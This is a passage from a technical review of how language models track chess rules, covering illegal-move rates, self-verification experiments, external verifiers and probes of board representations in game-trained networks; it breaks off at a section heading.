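White is in check and has eight pseudo-legal moves, three with the knight and five with the king. Three of them are illegal because they leave the king in check: the knight's moves to f4 and h4, and the king's move to e2, which is still on the rook's file. If the rook stood on h8 instead, all eight would be legal. A model that never tests whether a move leaves its king in check could easily make an illegal move in the first position, but would make none in the second. Its rate of illegal moves would therefore depend on how often it is in check, even though it applies the same rules in both positions.

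The side to move was in check on 54.0% of the random boards, compared with 3.4% of the random-move positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues report that positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model.

GPT-5 with moderate reasoning had the highest share. In standard notation, it made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check (about 59 of 270) and on 0.9% of the others (two of 230). When it was not in check, it was almost as reliable on random boards as on familiar openings.

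Check does not explain the whole increase in illegal moves. When GPT-4o was not in check, its illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7% on random-move positions to 51.7% on random boards. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning also made no illegal moves in the 17 random-move positions where it was in check. If it had made illegal moves there as often as on random boards where it was in check, the chance of 17 legal moves would have been about 1.5%.

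Checks on random boards seem harder than other checks. This could be because the boards are unfamiliar, or because scattered pieces attack the king from several directions at once and leave fewer legal replies. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare familiar and random positions with the same number of attackers and legal moves.

### Positions that cannot occur

*Beyond Accuracy* includes a set of 500 illegal positions. One had a white pawn on g1, and four models scored it as if it were normal. Others had two white kings, no black king or too many pawns.

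The prompt included instructions to check the position first and to return no score if it was illegal. It also listed the faults to look for, including pawns on the first or eighth rank. The models that scored the position with the pawn on g1 therefore failed to apply a rule stated in the prompt.

Counting the illegal positions that a model scores shows only the violations it missed. The next table shows how often the same models raised false alarms by refusing to score legal positions. It uses two of the study's other sets. One has positions from the first 20 half-moves of real games, where a half-move is one move by one player. The other has positions without pawns, which the researchers made by playing random moves and then removing the pawns. They also included a copy of each with the board rotated 180 degrees.

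| Model | Illegal positions scored | Legal game positions declined | Legal pawnless positions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10.0% | 0.9% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.4% | 10.8% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 55.8% | 0.4% | 22.5% |

The last two columns add up the published counts of missing scores, including a few cases in which a model said it was uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores to only 4.0% of the illegal positions, the lowest rate, but many of its answers were empty because it reached the token limit, so its false alarms are harder to count.

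All four models declined legal positions far more often when the positions were unusual. Grok 4.1 Fast declined 52.8% of the legal pawnless positions, nearly the same rate as for illegal positions (55.6%).

Turning a pawnless board by 180 degrees keeps the position legal but puts White's pieces where Black's usually stand. The study's six models declined 355 positions before the turn and 1,367 after it. In 818 of the later refusals, the model claimed that one side had more than one king. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reported white kings on both d1 and e1. Every turned board had exactly one king of each colour, so in these refusals the models applied a correct rule to a board they had misread.

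### Questions about the legal moves themselves

A single recommended move reveals little about how a model understands a position, because the model can choose an easy move. ChessQA instead requires complete lists. Wen and colleagues wrote 100 questions for each of 11 basic tasks. In one task the model must list all the legal moves of one piece, and in another every legal move in the position. In others it must identify which piece is giving check, which moves would give check, and which squares a piece can capture on, control or protect.

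The benchmark gives credit only if the model's list matches the correct one exactly, so small error rates compound as they do over a whole game. A model with a 99% chance of handling each of 30 legal moves correctly would produce the complete list only 74% of the time. GPT-5's 97% on the basic tasks is therefore a strong result, although this figure covers all 11 tasks, some of which have much shorter answers.

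Exact scoring gives every wrong answer zero, so it does not show why an answer was wrong. In the position with the knight on g2, the correct list has five moves. A model that lists all eight pseudo-legal moves has not tested the king's safety. A model that leaves out the knight's move to e3 may not have accounted for the knight's ability to block the check, or it may have put the knight on the wrong square.

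ChessQA's positions also come mostly from puzzles based on real games, so they are closer to familiar play than random boards are. This may help explain why GPT-5 did well on ChessQA but still made illegal moves on 12.4% of the random boards. The tests differ in other ways, including how they score answers.

Wen and colleagues read GPT-5's wrong answers and found two kinds of error that involve neither the board nor the rules. Sometimes the model analysed a position correctly but gave a different final move. At other times it claimed there was no answer when one existed. Comparing the final answer with the analysis might be enough to find the first kind of error.

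### Misread board, misapplied rule or wrong notation

An illegal move can have at least three causes. The model may have misread the position, misapplied a rule to a position it read correctly, or chosen a legal move and written it down incorrectly.

The effect of notation is the easiest to test, because Pleiss and colleagues collected each move in both standard and coordinate notation. Standard notation can be ambiguous. If two knights can reach d2, for example, Nd2 does not specify which one moves, and the researchers counted such answers as illegal. On the random-move positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed in about 29% of cases in standard notation and 21.0% in coordinate notation. Notation can therefore account for a substantial share of apparent rule violations, but not for the effect of unfamiliar positions, because failure rates rose steeply in both notations.

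The wording of the answer format seems to matter less. When Wen and colleagues replaced the examples of correctly formatted answers in their prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy stayed the same and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by less than one percentage point.

There is good evidence that models misread positions. The extra kings in *Beyond Accuracy* are one example, and ChessQA found that two models did better with a plain list of the pieces. But on positions from the opening phase of real games, the way the position is written often makes little difference. *Beyond Accuracy* gave models the same positions as FEN and as a description that named the square of every piece. The two evaluations differed by no more than the value of three pawns in 97.4% of cases for GPT-5.1, but in only 54.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. *Beyond Accuracy* did not test descriptions of the turned boards, where the models had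 the most trouble reading the FEN.

It is harder to show that a model has misapplied a rule. Pleiss and colleagues describe a random board on which White is in check and has a pawn on b7, one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured a piece with its knight, both ignoring the check. GPT-4o tried to move the pawn from b7 to g7, five squares sideways. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning found a legal but bad reply.

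GPT-4o's answer breaks the rules for pawns if the model represented the piece on b7 as a pawn, but a rook could make the same move along the rank. Similarly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 may have represented the attacking piece and failed to respond to it, or they may not have represented it. We can't tell which from the moves alone.

The best way to separate these causes is to have the model list the pieces in a position, name any piece giving check, and then choose a move in coordinates. If the list is wrong, the model has misread the board. If the list is right but the model overlooks a check, it has failed to work out which squares the pieces attack. If it names the attacker but still leaves its king in check, it has misapplied the rule. A second run with a correct list of pieces in the prompt would show how many of the errors come from misreading the board.

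ChessQA contains all three types of question, but its puzzle-based tasks use each puzzle only once, so its results do not show how a model does at each step on the same board. Pleiss and colleagues test models on unfamiliar boards but ask only for a move. Asking models ChessQA's questions about those boards would show whether unfamiliar positions mainly make the board harder to read or the rules harder to apply.

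## Asking a model to check its own answer

The most direct way to test whether a model can notice its own mistakes is to show it an answer it has just given and ask whether the answer is right. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, did this with GPT-4, then among the strongest models. A short program can decide exactly whether an answer to any of their tasks is valid, as a rules engine can for a chess move, though chess was not one of the tasks.

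- In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 once offered 6 / (1/4), which equals 24 but leaves out one of the 1s.
- In graph colouring, the model gives each point of a network one of a few colours, so that no two connected points share a colour.
- In Blocksworld, the model has to list actions that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. Like a chess move, an action may be possible in one state and impossible in the next. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the familiar names replaced by unrelated words such as "succumb".

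### Proposing, criticising and revising

GPT-4 first proposed an answer. In a separate query, it was given the problem and its proposed answer, and had to judge whether the answer was right and, if not, explain the error. If GPT-4 approved the answer, the process stopped. Otherwise, GPT-4 received the criticism and all its earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

This loop can fail if GPT-4 gives the wrong verdict, criticises an error that isn't there, or doesn't use correct criticism in its next attempt. Stechly and colleagues studied these failures separately. They tested GPT-4's verdicts and criticism on a prepared set of answers, then reran the loop with an exact program as the checker.

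The next table shows how often GPT-4's verdicts were wrong.

| Task | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 correctly judged 72.4% of 500 colourings. Rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%, because 382 of them were wrong. GPT-4 also approved a slightly larger share of the wrong colourings (25 of 382) than of the correct ones (5 of 118), so its approval was not a sign that a colouring was correct.

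These rates cover more than self-checking, because only 100 of the 500 colourings came from GPT-4. The researchers made the other 400, including correct colourings, random ones and correct ones with a single error added.

GPT-4's criticism was often false as well. For 72 of the researchers' 100 correct colourings, it cited a connection that did not exist, typically between two points of the same colour. A similar error in chess would be to report a check from a queen that isn't on the board.

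Sometimes the verdict contradicted the model's own analysis. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 worked out that some expressions equalled 24 but rejected them anyway. *Beyond Accuracy* records the opposite mistake in chess, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 once named the fault in an illegal position but still gave it a score.

When the prompt told GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict, its false alarms in the Game of 24 fell to 4.3% and its missed violations to 0.2%. The results on the other tasks were mixed. In graph colouring, false alarms fell to 60.2% but missed violations rose to 10.7%. In Blocksworld, missed violations fell to 7.6% but false alarms rose to 23.9%. Many newer models reason at length by default, so GPT-4's immediate verdicts are a poor guide to what they can do.

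### Replacing the checker with a program

Stechly and colleagues then compared the whole loop with several alternatives, using 100 problems per task. The programs they used as verifiers never accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | One try | Self-critique | Program reports only that the answer is wrong | Program names the first error | 15 separate tries, program picks |
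|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its correct answers and replaced many of them with wrong ones. It solved more problems on every task when a program checked its answers.

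For the last column, GPT-4 received the same prompt each time, with no criticism and no record of its earlier attempts, and the program accepted the first valid answer. This worked about as well as detailed feedback in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, and it used fewer tokens because the prompts did not grow. With 25 tries, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems, more than it solved with any kind of feedback over 15 rounds.

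Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. When they took the most common of 15 answers instead of using a verifier, the results were close to those of a single try.

Blocksworld is an exception to the finding that criticism matters little. GPT-4 solved 87% of the Blocksworld problems when the program named the first error in its plan, compared with 60% when the program reported only that the plan was wrong. A named error is similar to a witness in chess, such as the rook that gives check, so naming the rook might also help a model that has left its king in check.

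Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested self-critique on Blocksworld planning problems. GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems in one try, 55% when it critiqued its own plans and 88% when a program checked them. In the self-critique runs, 45 ended with an invalid plan, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those plans (84%).

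That is far above the 18.6% of missed violations in the later study, but the two figures measure different things. The earlier one counts only the last plan in each run, so it leaves out every invalid plan that GPT-4 rejected along the way. A loop also gives the checker many chances to make a mistake. If it misses 18.6% of invalid plans and checks five in a row, it has about a 64% chance of approving at least one.

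### What a fairly good checker does to legal moves

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 chess moves, of which 50 are illegal, and then checks each one. It catches 80% of the illegal moves and wrongly rejects 10% of the legal ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legal moves | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The checker rejects 135 moves, of which 95, or about 70%, are legal. It classifies 895 moves correctly, fewer than the 950 it would get right by accepting every move.

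The checker is still useful. Only 10 of the 865 accepted moves are illegal, or 1.2%, compared with 5% before checking. If the model replaces each rejected move with a new one that is just as likely to be legal, and repeats this until it accepts one, its chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one rises from about 13% to 63%. But the checker also rejects 95 legal moves, some of which may have been good. If a position has only one legal move and the checker rejects it, the model has only illegal moves left to choose from.

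A rejection is more likely to be correct when the model proposes illegal moves more often. With this checker, most rejections are correct only if more than one proposed move in nine is illegal. If 30% of the moves are illegal, 240 of the 310 rejections (77%) are correct. If one move in 400 is illegal, only about 2% are. The checker may therefore help a model that often proposes illegal moves, but mostly reject legal moves when used with a model that rarely does.

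In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measure the benefit of a checker by its "verifier gain", the percentage of accepted answers that are correct minus the percentage of all answers that were correct before checking. In the chess example, verifier gain is 3.8 percentage points (98.8 minus 95.0). The researchers tested 144 pairings of a model that solves problems with a model that checks the answers. Verifier gain was a good predictor of how much accuracy improved when the solver made up to ten attempts, stopping once the checker accepted an answer.

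### A chess verifier that lists the legal moves

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) used an external verifier with language models playing chess. He tested small open models on the 600 positions in 300 checkmate puzzles. Two of them, RedPajama 3B and OpenLLaMA 3B, are general-purpose models from 2023 with about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A third, ChessGPT-Base, is RedPajama trained further on chess games and chess writing.

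| Model | Legal move: one try | Legal move: ten tries | Legal move: with verifier | Best move: one try | Best move: ten tries | Best move: with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | 19.3% | 50.8% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 5.5% | 51.5% | 81.3% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 12.1% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 27.9% | 58.7% | 33.8% |

The model received no feedback on its ten tries, and one success was enough. With the verifier, it also had up to ten tries, but each rejected move came with an explanation. The verifier first checked whether the move was legal, then used Stockfish to test whether it was good enough.

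These explanations gave the model a lot of help. In one example, the model proposed an illegal rook capture on c7. The verifier replied with a list of all 50 legal moves and an instruction to choose one. RedPajama's rise from 50.8% to 95.3% therefore probably shows mainly that it can copy a move from a list. ChessArena found the same effect when the list was in the prompt from the start.

The list could also explain much of the improvement in best moves. If a position has 40 legal moves and only one of them is good enough, ten different random picks from the list will include it 25% of the time. RedPajama found a good enough move in 21.2% of positions, so this result doesn't show that it learned to judge moves from the feedback.

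ChessGPT-Base did much better with ten tries and no feedback than with the verifier. Tang suggests that a verifier helps less when a model has already learned part of what the verifier checks. The long rejection messages may also have been hard for a small model to process, but Tang did not test this.

A verifier of this kind can guarantee that the harness never plays an illegal move, whichever model it uses. But the guarantee comes from the program, which a person or a model has to write first.

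### Training a model to check

GPT-4 had no special training in judging its own answers for these tests. Later researchers have tried to train models to do this, mostly with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) describes an early method called SCoRe. The model answers a question, receives a prompt that warns of a possible error without revealing whether there is one, and answers again. Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems on the first attempt but only 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

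When the researchers rewarded only correct second answers, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. In effect, it had become a verifier that accepts everything. SCoRe counters this with two stages of training:

1. The model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. This leaves it with mistakes to correct.
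2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus of α × (second score − first score), where α is a positive number. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Correcting a mistake therefore earns an extra α, spoiling a correct answer costs α, and leaving the answer unchanged earns no bonus.

After training, the model solved 60.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. It now spoiled a correct answer on only 1.4% of the problems and corrected a wrong one on 5.8%, which is still only about one in seven of its first-attempt mistakes. The model may have noticed other mistakes but failed to fix them, so the result doesn't show how many it detected.

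In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs, including its own. Without such training, a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer tended to label it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

The researchers first trained the verifier to grade proofs. Mathematicians had graded the proofs as 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors) or 1 (complete), and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its grade was to theirs. But it could still grade a bad proof correctly while citing flaws that didn't exist. So the researchers trained another model to check whether the cited flaws were real and justified the grade, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's score. In chess, a verifier that rejected a move for leaving the king in check would be rewarded only if the attacking piece it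 named was really there.

The model that writes proofs then learned to assess them too. If its answer has the right format, its reward is:

R = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade) × (quality of its analysis)

Suppose the verifier grades a proof 0. The model's reward is 0 if it rates the proof as perfect, and 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and correctly explains why. The reward for a complete proof, correctly rated as complete, is 1. Reporting a mistake therefore increases the reward, but fixing it before answering increases the reward more.

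The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, rather than the model itself. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. On problems it could not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

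Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small models on mathematics in two separate ways. The first method rewarded a model only for correct answers, and the second only for judging its own answers correctly. The second method used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that always approved would be right only half the time. The next table shows how often each model correctly judged solutions by a different model.

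| Model | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to answer does not bring a matching improvement in checking. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but the largest model's checking improved by almost the same amount with either kind of training. Training to check also improved the models' answers about as much as training to answer did. Averaged over six sets of problems, the largest model solved 38.4% after learning to check and 38.9% after learning to answer. It wrote about a quarter as much text after learning to check as it did after learning to answer.

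None of these three methods has a published result on chess legality, but chess would suit them well because a rules engine could supply all the labels. Most moves by a good model are legal, so it would be especially important to balance the training data, as Chen and colleagues did.

### When checking is easier than generating

Much of the early optimism about self-critique came from the fact that, for some problems, checking a solution takes far less computation than finding one. A program can check a graph colouring by looking at each connection once, but finding a colouring may require a long search. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this difference helps a language model, which may recall likely answers instead of carrying out either procedure.

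Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that how much checking helped depended on the type of task. It helped most with Sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less with matrix multiplication, where a model usually has to repeat the calculation to check it, and with factual questions, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't easily recognise a wrong answer about it.

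Finding a strong chess move may require a long search, while checking whether it is legal takes five steps. But finding just a legal move requires the same five steps, whether the model carries them out before or after choosing. Choosing may even be easier than checking, because the model can pick a simple pawn move and avoid the difficult pieces, while a checker has to judge whatever move it receives.

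A separate check can still catch a mistake if the model skipped a step the first time. A model that moved its knight without considering its king's safety may notice the problem when it has to look for attacks on the king. This benefit shrinks if the model already checks itself while reasoning. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% of answers by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from a further round of self-checking.

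### Errors that generator and checker share

Checking a move helps little if the model repeats the mistake that produced it. A model that misreads a bishop on d4 as being on c4 may well do so again when it checks the move. It will then approve an illegal move even if it applies every rule correctly.

There is good evidence that models tend to accept their own wrong answers and those of similar models. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the checker came from a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Models that were better at solving problems also tended to miss more errors in their own work, even though they were better at judging answers from other families.

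*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. Six models judged the same wrong answers, including their own, without knowing which model had written them. The study adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, since either could also lead a model to accept many of its own wrong answers. Reading an image and reading a chess position are different tasks, but in both, a model must read the input correctly before it can apply its knowledge.

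Suppose that, in the earlier example, 20 of the 50 illegal moves came from failing to test the king's safety and 30 from misreading the board. When the model checks its moves, it catches 19 of the first group but only 6 of the second, so 25 illegal moves pass instead of 10. They make up 2.8% of the accepted moves, compared with 1.2% in the original example and 5% with no check. The shared errors therefore remove much of the benefit of checking, but not all of it.

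Checking has no benefit only if the checker rejects illegal moves no more often than legal ones. When GPT-4 checked graph colourings, it rejected incorrect ones less often than correct ones. A checker with different information, such as a correct list of the pieces, should share fewer errors with the model that chose the move. So should a checker from another model family, though it may miss other errors.

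Training can also introduce shared errors. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the model that wrote proofs started as a copy of the verifier, and in the last two rounds of training the verifier's repeated checks replaced human grading. If every check overlooked the same flaw, the procedure would label the proof correct and train the next verifier to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements.

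## Networks trained to track the board and the rules

General-purpose language models learn chess from a small part of their training text. Networks trained only on board games make far fewer illegal moves. They show how much of the legality check a network can learn, and whether it also learns to recognise illegal moves.

### Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, and a single move can change many of them.

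The network received only the sequence of squares on which the players had placed their discs. It had no information about the rules, the colours or even which squares are next to each other. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 tournament games. In games the networks hadn't seen, their most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% of the time after training on tournament games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

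Memorising games can't explain the low error rate. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the rate rose only to 0.02%.

The much larger training set probably accounts for part of the difference between the two versions. But random games also contain bad moves, which helps a network tell illegal moves from bad ones. Balogh and Jelasity point out that well-played games do not help with this.

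### Reading the board from the activations

When a network processes a sequence, each layer produces numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict a fact from these numbers, such as whether a square holds a black disc, a white disc or nothing. If the probe is accurate, the activations probably contain that information.

A probe at the seventh of Othello-GPT's eight layers was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26.2% when Li and colleagues applied it to a network with random settings. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong about at least 20.4% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes do work if they label each disc as belonging to the player to move or the opponent,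 instead of as black or white.

Linear probes are better evidence than more complicated ones, which might compute part of the board themselves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with accuracy of up to 99%, and represented it in similar ways.

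Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did the same for chess. He trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. The smaller network's moves were legal 99.6% of the time, and the larger one's 99.8%. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

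Karvonen's linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares from the larger network, compared with 74.7% from a network with random settings. On a 64-square board, 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four positions, although only one move in 500 was illegal. Some of these errors may come from the probe rather than the network, and others may not have affected the move. The probes also cover only the pieces, not castling or en passant rights.

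### Deleting a piece inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Researchers test whether the network uses it by changing the activations and checking whether the predicted moves change too.

Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, but left the list of past moves unchanged. The predicted moves then tended to fit the altered board, which suggests that the network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

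Karvonen's chess test had four steps:

1. Find a piece that the network is about to move, such as a white pawn on c2.
2. Remove the piece from a copy of the real board.
3. Subtract the probe's pattern for "pawn on c2" from the activations, without changing the game record.
4. Generate five new moves and check them against both boards.

The next table shows the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

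| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal on the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, unchanged | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, unchanged | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unchanged networks did badly on the second board mostly because they tried to move the missing piece. After the deletion, they usually played moves that were legal without that piece. Some of the remaining errors probably occurred because the method also made the positions of other pieces less distinct. When Karvonen used the deletion strength that worked best for each position, about 98% of the moves were legal.

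The result also shows how an illegal move can arise. According to the game record, a pawn was still on c2, but the network sometimes illegally moved another piece there. A network that misplaces a piece without outside interference would probably do the same, because its moves would fit the board it represents rather than the real one.

Othello-GPT shows some sign of internal correction. When Li and colleagues changed its representation of the board at one layer, later layers partly undid the change, so the researchers repeated it at every layer that followed. The later layers still draw on unchanged earlier activations, which helps restore the original board but produces no signal that a move is illegal.

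Karvonen's experiments also suggest that weak play doesn't always mean a lack of ability. When each game began with 20 random moves, the larger network's score against the weakest setting of Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding an activation pattern associated with strong players raised the score to 43.2%. The network had apparently been predicting weak players' moves, because weak players are more likely to reach such positions. Imitating weak players can't directly explain illegal moves, though, because the game records contain no illegal moves by players of any strength.

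### The same position by two routes

A player can make legal moves at a high rate while knowing very little about the board. In Connect Four, for example, players drop discs into seven columns that hold six each, and a move is legal if the column isn't full. If both players choose columns at random without looking at the board, none of the first six moves can be illegal, and the fifteenth has about a 1% chance of being illegal.

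Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, therefore designed stricter tests, drawing on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the study of formal languages. For chess, the theorem implies that two move sequences lead to the same position, as far as the rules are concerned, exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

Suppose one game begins g1f3 g8f6 b1c3 b8c6 and another begins b1c3 b8c6 g1f3 g8f6. The knights reach the same squares in a different order, so a consistent model should allow the same continuations in both games. A model could fail this test even if its most probable move is legal in both games.

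A consistent model should also distinguish between different positions, even if they differ only in castling rights. A model that has lost track of these rights may play only legal moves until it castles illegally.

Vafa and colleagues tested models on games, logic puzzles and navigation. The models did well on existing tests, but the researchers' new tests showed that the models represented the rules and positions much less consistently than it had seemed. This inconsistency can make a model fail at tasks that differ only slightly from the original one.

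Balogh and Jelasity similarly warn that accurate probes may wrongly suggest that a model is sound. They also point out a weakness in the tests by Vafa and colleagues. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the tests need a threshold above which a continuation counts as allowed, and the results are sensitive to the threshold chosen.

These findings are compatible with the probe results. A network can represent nearly every square correctly in ordinary games and still treat the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it. Probes mostly measure average accuracy, but a verifier also has to be right in the rare positions where the network fails.

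### One model for positions, moves and results

A network trained only on past moves has to work out the rules by itself. Toshniwal and colleagues found that providing the board during training improved their chess models when training data was scarce. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind took this approach much further in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*.

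Their model, MAV (short for "multi-action-value"), is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters. Transformers are the type of network used in nearly all current language models, but MAV was trained only on board games written as text: chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The chess data alone contained 3.1 billion positions.

Each training example starts with commands that specify what the model has to produce:

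- **Next position.** The model receives a position and a move, and writes out the position that follows.
- **Legal moves and their values.** It lists either a given number of legal moves or all of them, with an estimate of the chance of winning after each. In chess, these estimates come from Stockfish.
- **Result.** If the game is over, it gives the result instead of a list of moves.
- **Best move.** It names the move that the game engine would choose.

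The researchers put the listed moves in random order. With a fixed order, a model that skipped a move could not go back and add it. They also sometimes requested more moves than were legal, so the model had to learn when a list was complete.

A complete list also separates terrible moves, which appear with a low value, from illegal ones, which don't appear at all.

An earlier chess transformer from Google DeepMind, by Ruoss and colleagues (2024), also learned from Stockfish to estimate the value of moves. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess without searching ahead. But it had to evaluate each move separately and needed an ordinary program to supply the legal moves. In clearly winning positions, it sometimes needed Stockfish to choose between moves. MAV played chess about as well without this help.

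Schultz and colleagues tested MAV on chess puzzles and on random boards, including some positions that can't occur in a legal game. They excluded boards where both kings were in check or one side was checkmated.

| Measure | Puzzles | Random boards |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen move is legal | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Listed moves that are legal | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Legal moves that appear in the list | 100.0% | 99.7% |
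| Next position is correct | 100.0% | 99.6% |

MAV chose an illegal move on only 0.4% of random boards, while GPT-5 with moderate reasoning did so on 12.4% of the random boards in the study by Pleiss and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of boards differ, but it shows that a transformer can handle very unusual positions without reasoning in words.

MAV's results in ordinary games don't come from memorised positions either, since almost none of its positions between moves 20 and 50 appeared in the training data. Its success with the rules didn't extend to Hex, because it had too little training in tracking Hex positions. An ordinary program handled the rules there instead.

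### Searching on the model's own positions

A chess program that searches ahead normally uses a rules engine to produce each new position and its legal moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier game-playing system, did this too. Schultz and colleagues used a similar search method but replaced the rules engine with MAV.

The search starts from the current position and MAV's list of moves. At each step, a control program follows a promising line of play and gives MAV the last position in that line and a new move. MAV returns the next position, its legal moves and their values, and the program uses these to update its estimates for the moves that led there. After a fixed number of steps, the program plays the move it has explored most often.

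With this search, MAV's estimated chess rating rose from 2923 to 2988 at 100 steps per move and to 3209 at 2,000 steps. The last rating is close to that of Stockfish at level 19, but MAV needed about 12 minutes per move, while Stockfish had two seconds. Schultz and colleagues caution that the ratings are not accurate because they are tied to a scale for fast games, which MAV could not play at the required speed.

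The control program rejects MAV's output only if it is in the wrong format. Suppose MAV lists the pinned knight's move from e2 to f4 as legal and correctly writes out the resulting board. The format is valid, so the search continues from a position in which White has illegally left the king in check.

If MAV got 0.4% of positions wrong, as it did on the random boards, a search with 2,000 steps would contain about eight wrong positions. In ordinary games the number would be much lower. Errors this rare will seldom change the final move, so MAV can play very well even though nothing in the search detects them. In the test games themselves, an ordinary game program still applied the rules.

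Schultz and colleagues also trained a version of MAV to write out the search as text, without a control program. In one chess position, it first rated a move to d6 highest, then looked further ahead and found that a capture on g6 was the only winning move. The researchers describe this as evidence that the model can correct itself. However, it corrected a poor move, which is different from noticing an illegal one.

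### A language model that reads a chess network

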